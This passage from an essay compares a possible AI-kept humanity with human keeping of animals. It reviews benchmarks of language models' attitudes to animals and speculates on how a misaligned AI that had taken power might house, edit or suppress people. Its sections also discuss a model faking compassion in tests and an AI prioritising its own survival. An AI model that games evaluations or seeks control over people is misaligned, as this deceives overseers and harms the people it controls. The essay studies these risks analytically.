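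Suppose the AI wanted its thank-you messages to come from living people. No human keeper has had quite this motive, but it resembles a farmer's, since the AI would want what people produce and have no reason to protect anything else about them. The comparison with farming would then suggest that the AI would use few resources to house people and would replace them if something else produced better messages. We could not infer from farming whether the AI would let people raise their own children, because that would depend on whether parents write more thank-you messages. Other motives might not resemble any human one, even loosely. For example, an AI might keep people alive only because it had never decided what to do with them.

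The best reason to expect more familiar motives is that AI developers train their models on human writing, which Sutskever has described as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". This writing includes farming manuals, tributes to dead dogs and arguments for animal rights, and the way people write about animals affects what a model learns. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), researchers trained a small model on pairs of passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature of wording. Nine of the ten features tested changed the model's stance.

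Developers also try to choose which human qualities a model acquires. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, expresses the hope that their creators can "help them embody the best in humanity". A model can learn what jealousy is from novels without becoming jealous. Human writing also contains the reasons people give for eating animals they admit can suffer.

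### How today's models weigh animals' interests

If models learn human attitudes from text, they should favour roughly the animals that people favour, and in most tests they do. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 statements expressing speciesism, which means treating an individual worse because of its species. One example was praise for a soft new jacket made of pigskin. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong.

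The same researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied 59% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

Seven models also answered rescue dilemmas that psychologists had previously given to people. If one boat held a human and another held dogs or pigs, the models nearly always saved the human, even over a hundred animals. They favoured humans more strongly than adults or children had shown in their own answers. In another dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. When the two had equal mental abilities, people still favoured the human, but the models showed no preference. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five of the seven models chose to save it.

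Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental ability rather than species. That principle would be bad for people living under a superintelligent AI, because they would no longer be the most capable beings. But the dilemma drew attention to mental ability, and the models might have given similar weight to an irrelevant difference if the researchers had emphasised that instead.

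A model's concern for animals can also weaken when a user argues with it. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in about 1,088 conversations each. A user might first ask which anti-barking collar to buy. The user then asks directly about the animal's welfare and pushes back three times, for example by arguing that stricter standards would ruin farmers. A second AI model scores how well the first keeps to its position, from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76 and Gemini Flash Lite 0.31.

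The models scored highest at defending companion animals, with an average of 0.60, followed by wild animals at 0.52, farmed animals at 0.46 and invertebrates at 0.40. This order resembles the usual human ranking. However, the conversations about dogs and shrimps also involved different situations, which may account for most of the gap. When Luong and colleagues changed only the animal in a scenario, the average difference was about 0.03. It is probably easier to persuade a model to stop defending an animal when the conversation is about food than when it is about a pet.

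The best-known series of tests began in 2025 with AnimalHarmBench, which measured whether a model's answers made harm to animals more likely. However, a model could do well by refusing to answer or by treating any legal practice as acceptable. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* describes a replacement with 26 questions. Another AI model marks the answers on 13 criteria, such as whether an answer considers the animals' interests and suggests realistic ways to reduce harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Grok 4 Fast 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.65.

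These scores are hard to interpret. One model chose to save a wild boar over a farmed pig because people can breed more pigs. It lost marks for this, and a reader reasonably asked what was prejudiced about that reasoning. The scores also fall in a narrow range. A model playing a strict follower of Descartes, who thought of animals as machines, scores around 0.56, while one playing an opponent of speciesism scores about 0.84.

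The developers later renamed the test ANIMA. One of them, the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), also publishes a ranking of models. According to its article on the ranking, Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, models get nearly perfect marks if they see the criteria first. Evidently they can give compassionate answers but don't usually do so without seeing the criteria.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do rather than what they write about animals. Ten models arranged outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. One customer in Seville wanted an authentic local spectacle, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to that, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided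 it only 19% of the time.

These results partly reflect the models doing what customers asked, because the researchers made the harmful outing the closest match to the request. The researchers also have no figures for human travel agents, who might book the bullfight too. But when the researchers told the models to act for an ethical travel company that cared about animals, every model improved, by between 17 and 77 percentage points. The models were more likely to avoid an activity if concern for the animals made up a large share of the public discussion about it, but the total amount of criticism did not clearly predict their choices. They avoided a captive dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time, although parks like that also attract plenty of criticism.

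Results like these can change quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 came last in CaML's ranking, according to the Faunalytics article, and its successor, Opus 4.6, came first. A small Llama model's score on AnimalHarmBench 2.0 rose from 0.555 to 0.723 after researchers trained it on 3,000 documents written to encourage compassion. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes this kind of training, found that the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

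A powerful future AI will have gone through far more training than that, perhaps of kinds nobody has invented yet. If it is misaligned, its training will have failed in some way that its developers did not notice or could not fix. It might give compassionate answers in tests because it knew people wanted them. Today's results suggest that models can pick up human attitudes to animals from human writing, but they are very weak evidence about which attitudes, if any, would survive in an AI that had taken power.

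*MORU*, a companion to the animal test, covers aliens, digital minds and vulnerable humans instead of animals. CaML reports in the Faunalytics article that models rank in much the same order on both tests, which suggests that compassion may be a general trait. If so, an AI that was considerate towards mice might also be considerate towards people, which would be encouraging. But CaML helped to develop both tests, and they may reward the same style of answer.

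### Proposed reasons for an AI to care about weaker beings

Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that companies should aim to build an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning beings that can feel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too.

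His argument starts from human empathy for animals. People need to predict what others will do, and he thinks the brain does this most efficiently with the same circuits it uses to model itself. Someone who sees a dog limping would then understand its pain partly through their own capacity for pain, and so would feel some concern. An AI that modelled others as it models itself might come to care about them in the same way.

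But it is possible to understand a being without caring about it. A swindler needs to know what his victim hopes for, and a good slaughterhouse designer needs to know what frightens cattle. Later in the interview, Sutskever said that evolution had built social desires into people, such as wanting others to think well of them, and that he found it mysterious how evolution had done this. If those desires needed special wiring, empathy may have needed it too, in which case an AI would not get empathy just by making good predictions.

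An AI could also misjudge what people want by assuming they are like itself. If it could be switched off and restarted without harm, it might not see why people would object to being frozen for a century. Patel raised a separate problem, that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. An AI that cared about all sentient beings equally might have little reason to reserve land or energy for humans.

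In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes a more calculating reason for kindness. An AI might treat weaker beings as it hopes a stronger one will treat it. He calls this "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity, because the stronger AI would have the same reason to be kind if it expected to meet something stronger still. The idea is close to the rule that Vinge attributed to Good.

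This argument works only if an AI's kindness to humans makes a stronger AI more likely to be kind to it. An AI that built its own successor could design it to be friendly, which would be much more reliable than setting a good example. If the successor came from somewhere else, it might not know or care how the first AI had behaved. People who fear superintelligent AI have the same reason to treat chickens well, but few of them seem to have changed their diet because of it. Even an AI that followed the rule of treating humans as it hoped to be treated might apply it badly. If it hoped that its successor would keep a copy of it in storage, it could conclude that putting people in storage was acceptable.

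Van Belle gives a "high" confidence rating to both this principle and the principle that an AI would put its own needs above those of humans. But he says no empirical evidence supports any of the eight principles he lists.

Researchers at IBM have proposed judging an AI by how it treats weaker beings. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, call their idea the Shepherd Test, after a shepherd who protects the flock and sometimes kills some of it. They give an AI four scores from 0 to 1:

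- *I*, how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals
- *C*, how far it controls what they do
- *K*, how much care it gives them without any direct benefit to itself
- *P*, how much priority it gives to its own survival

To pass, the AI must reach a threshold on every score. The thresholds for *I*, *C* and *P* are well above 0.5, while the one for *K* is in an intermediate range. The AI should also be able to justify its behaviour morally.

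The paper describes an experiment, which nobody has yet run, in which a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a robotic pet that needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for running the house well. It might help the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, restrict the cleaning robot's movements to save power, or leave the pet uncharged.

The test's main problem is its standard for passing. An AI that looked after weaker beings and never exploited them would fail, because its score for *I* would be too low. Yet Bouneffouf and colleagues say that an AI that passed would recognise the danger of domesticating humans and avoid it. The scoring makes more sense as a warning sign, and they do describe the abilities it measures as potentially dangerous. The test also can't show that an AI would naturally treat people as people treat animals, because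 they chose human treatment of animals as the standard for passing.

### What a richer keeper would still take away

An AI as rich as Greenblatt expects could afford to grant many freedoms that farmers and zoos withhold. Whether money and technology would help depends on why the keeper withholds a freedom.

| Cause of the sacrifice | Animal example | What a far richer and more capable keeper could do |
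|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A farmer gives a hen little space because more would make her eggs dearer | Give her plenty of space |
| Limited technology | A researcher kills a mouse to examine its brain cell by cell | Scan the brain in detail and let the mouse live |
| The motive itself | A farmer sends a broiler to slaughter because he sells its meat | Make the meat without a chicken, and stop keeping chickens |

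In the last case, technology can spare the chicken only by making it unnecessary. The same could be true of humans kept by an AI. An AI studying how real people cope with grief would need some of them to lose someone they loved, however rich the AI was. A good enough simulation would spare people that loss, but the AI would then have no use for them.

Many sacrifices have more than one cause. Better contraceptives might have saved Nuremberg's baboons, but so might a different choice about which species got the space. Similarly, an AI with enormous resources could still consider them scarce if it had ambitious plans for all of them.

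A keeper's greater ability could make captivity worse as well as better. The Ontario turkey raised a chick only because she could fly over the sanctuary's fence and hide her nest. A more capable keeper would have found the eggs. Dog owners can neuter a dog or lock the door, but they can't remove just its wish to go outside. An AI might be able to do that to a person within hours.

A keeper has to think sparing someone is worth doing, even when it takes almost nothing. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HarvestBench* with a game in which nine language models directed tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 extra units out of roughly 200. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

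In one version, the instructions said that moral conduct would count towards the crew's score. Five of the six reasoning models in the comparison then drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six drove over more than 84%. In one such case, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Some models ran over animals even when going around them used no extra fuel.

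Avoiding the animals did little to slow the harvest. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn while running over only 3 animals in 712 encounters when its instructions mentioned morality. Some models still ran over more animals when avoiding them took more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when a detour took 1 unit of fuel and nearly 39% when it took 8.

The moral instruction was also easy to undermine. Adding four bullet points about how the tractor worked raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%, although none mentioned animals. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the operating instructions led the models to think like machine operators instead of moral agents.

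These pigs were imaginary, and some models remarked that they were playing a game. A model that flattens a pig in a game may not be willing to kill a real one. The prompt also stated that anything except a rock could be flattened without penalty, which encouraged the models to treat animals as objects. Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that an AI might neglect a tiny priority, as Greenblatt worries. The models could clearly take animals into account, but mostly didn't when nothing in their instructions prompted them to.

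### Whether humans would lose more than animals

Four human abilities affect how much captivity would harm people. Foresight would make an early death worse. As far as anyone can tell, a farmed pig doesn't spend the month before slaughter dreading it. People who knew that an AI killed everyone at fifty could dread it from childhood and would give up on plans that needed more time. They could also worry for decades that the AI might stop keeping them. But foresight makes some suffering easier to bear. A surgical patient knows that the pain has a purpose and will probably end, whereas a cow in a restraint may know neither.

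Knowing that they were captive would usually add to the harm to humans. A farmed mink may miss having water to swim in, but it probably doesn't resent being owned. A person could resent being owned even in a comfortable house with a large garden. The AI could avoid this resentment by hiding the captivity, as the producers do in *The Truman Show*, but on Cochrane's view of liberty the people it kept would still be harmed.

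Language would help people most if their keeper wanted to treat them well. Nobody could ask the retired research chimpanzees whether they wanted to move, but an AI could ask people where they wanted to live and whether a treatment hurt. People could also comfort one another by talking, which might make captivity more bearable. But parents could tell their children what life had been like before captivity, so even people born into it could know what they had lost. Unlike a farmer with hens, the AI could also use language to deceive people or persuade them to accept their situation.

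The ability to object and organise could protect people or provoke the AI into treating them more harshly. History has examples of both. After enslaved people rebelled near the Stono River in South Carolina in 1739, the colony passed a law restricting their freedom to travel, gather and learn to write. In Haiti, enslaved people began a revolt in 1791 that eventually ended slavery there. The outcome depended partly on how much power the rebels could gather, and people living under an AI that controlled the whole world would probably have very little. A strike could still work if the AI needed their willing effort. Otherwise, the AI might separate people or watch them more closely to prevent organised resistance, which farmers don't have to guard against with cows.

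People would therefore probably suffer more than animals from a shortened life, an insecure future or the loss of control over their plans. The comparison is less clear for pain and cramped housing, because an animal may be just as distressed as a person and can't understand what is happening to it.

All of this assumes that the AI leaves human minds roughly as they are. It might instead breed or edit people to worry less about the future and never think of leaving. Captivity would then distress them less, but they would have lost some of the abilities that now distinguish people from farm animals. The more the AI changed them in this way, the better the comparison would fit.
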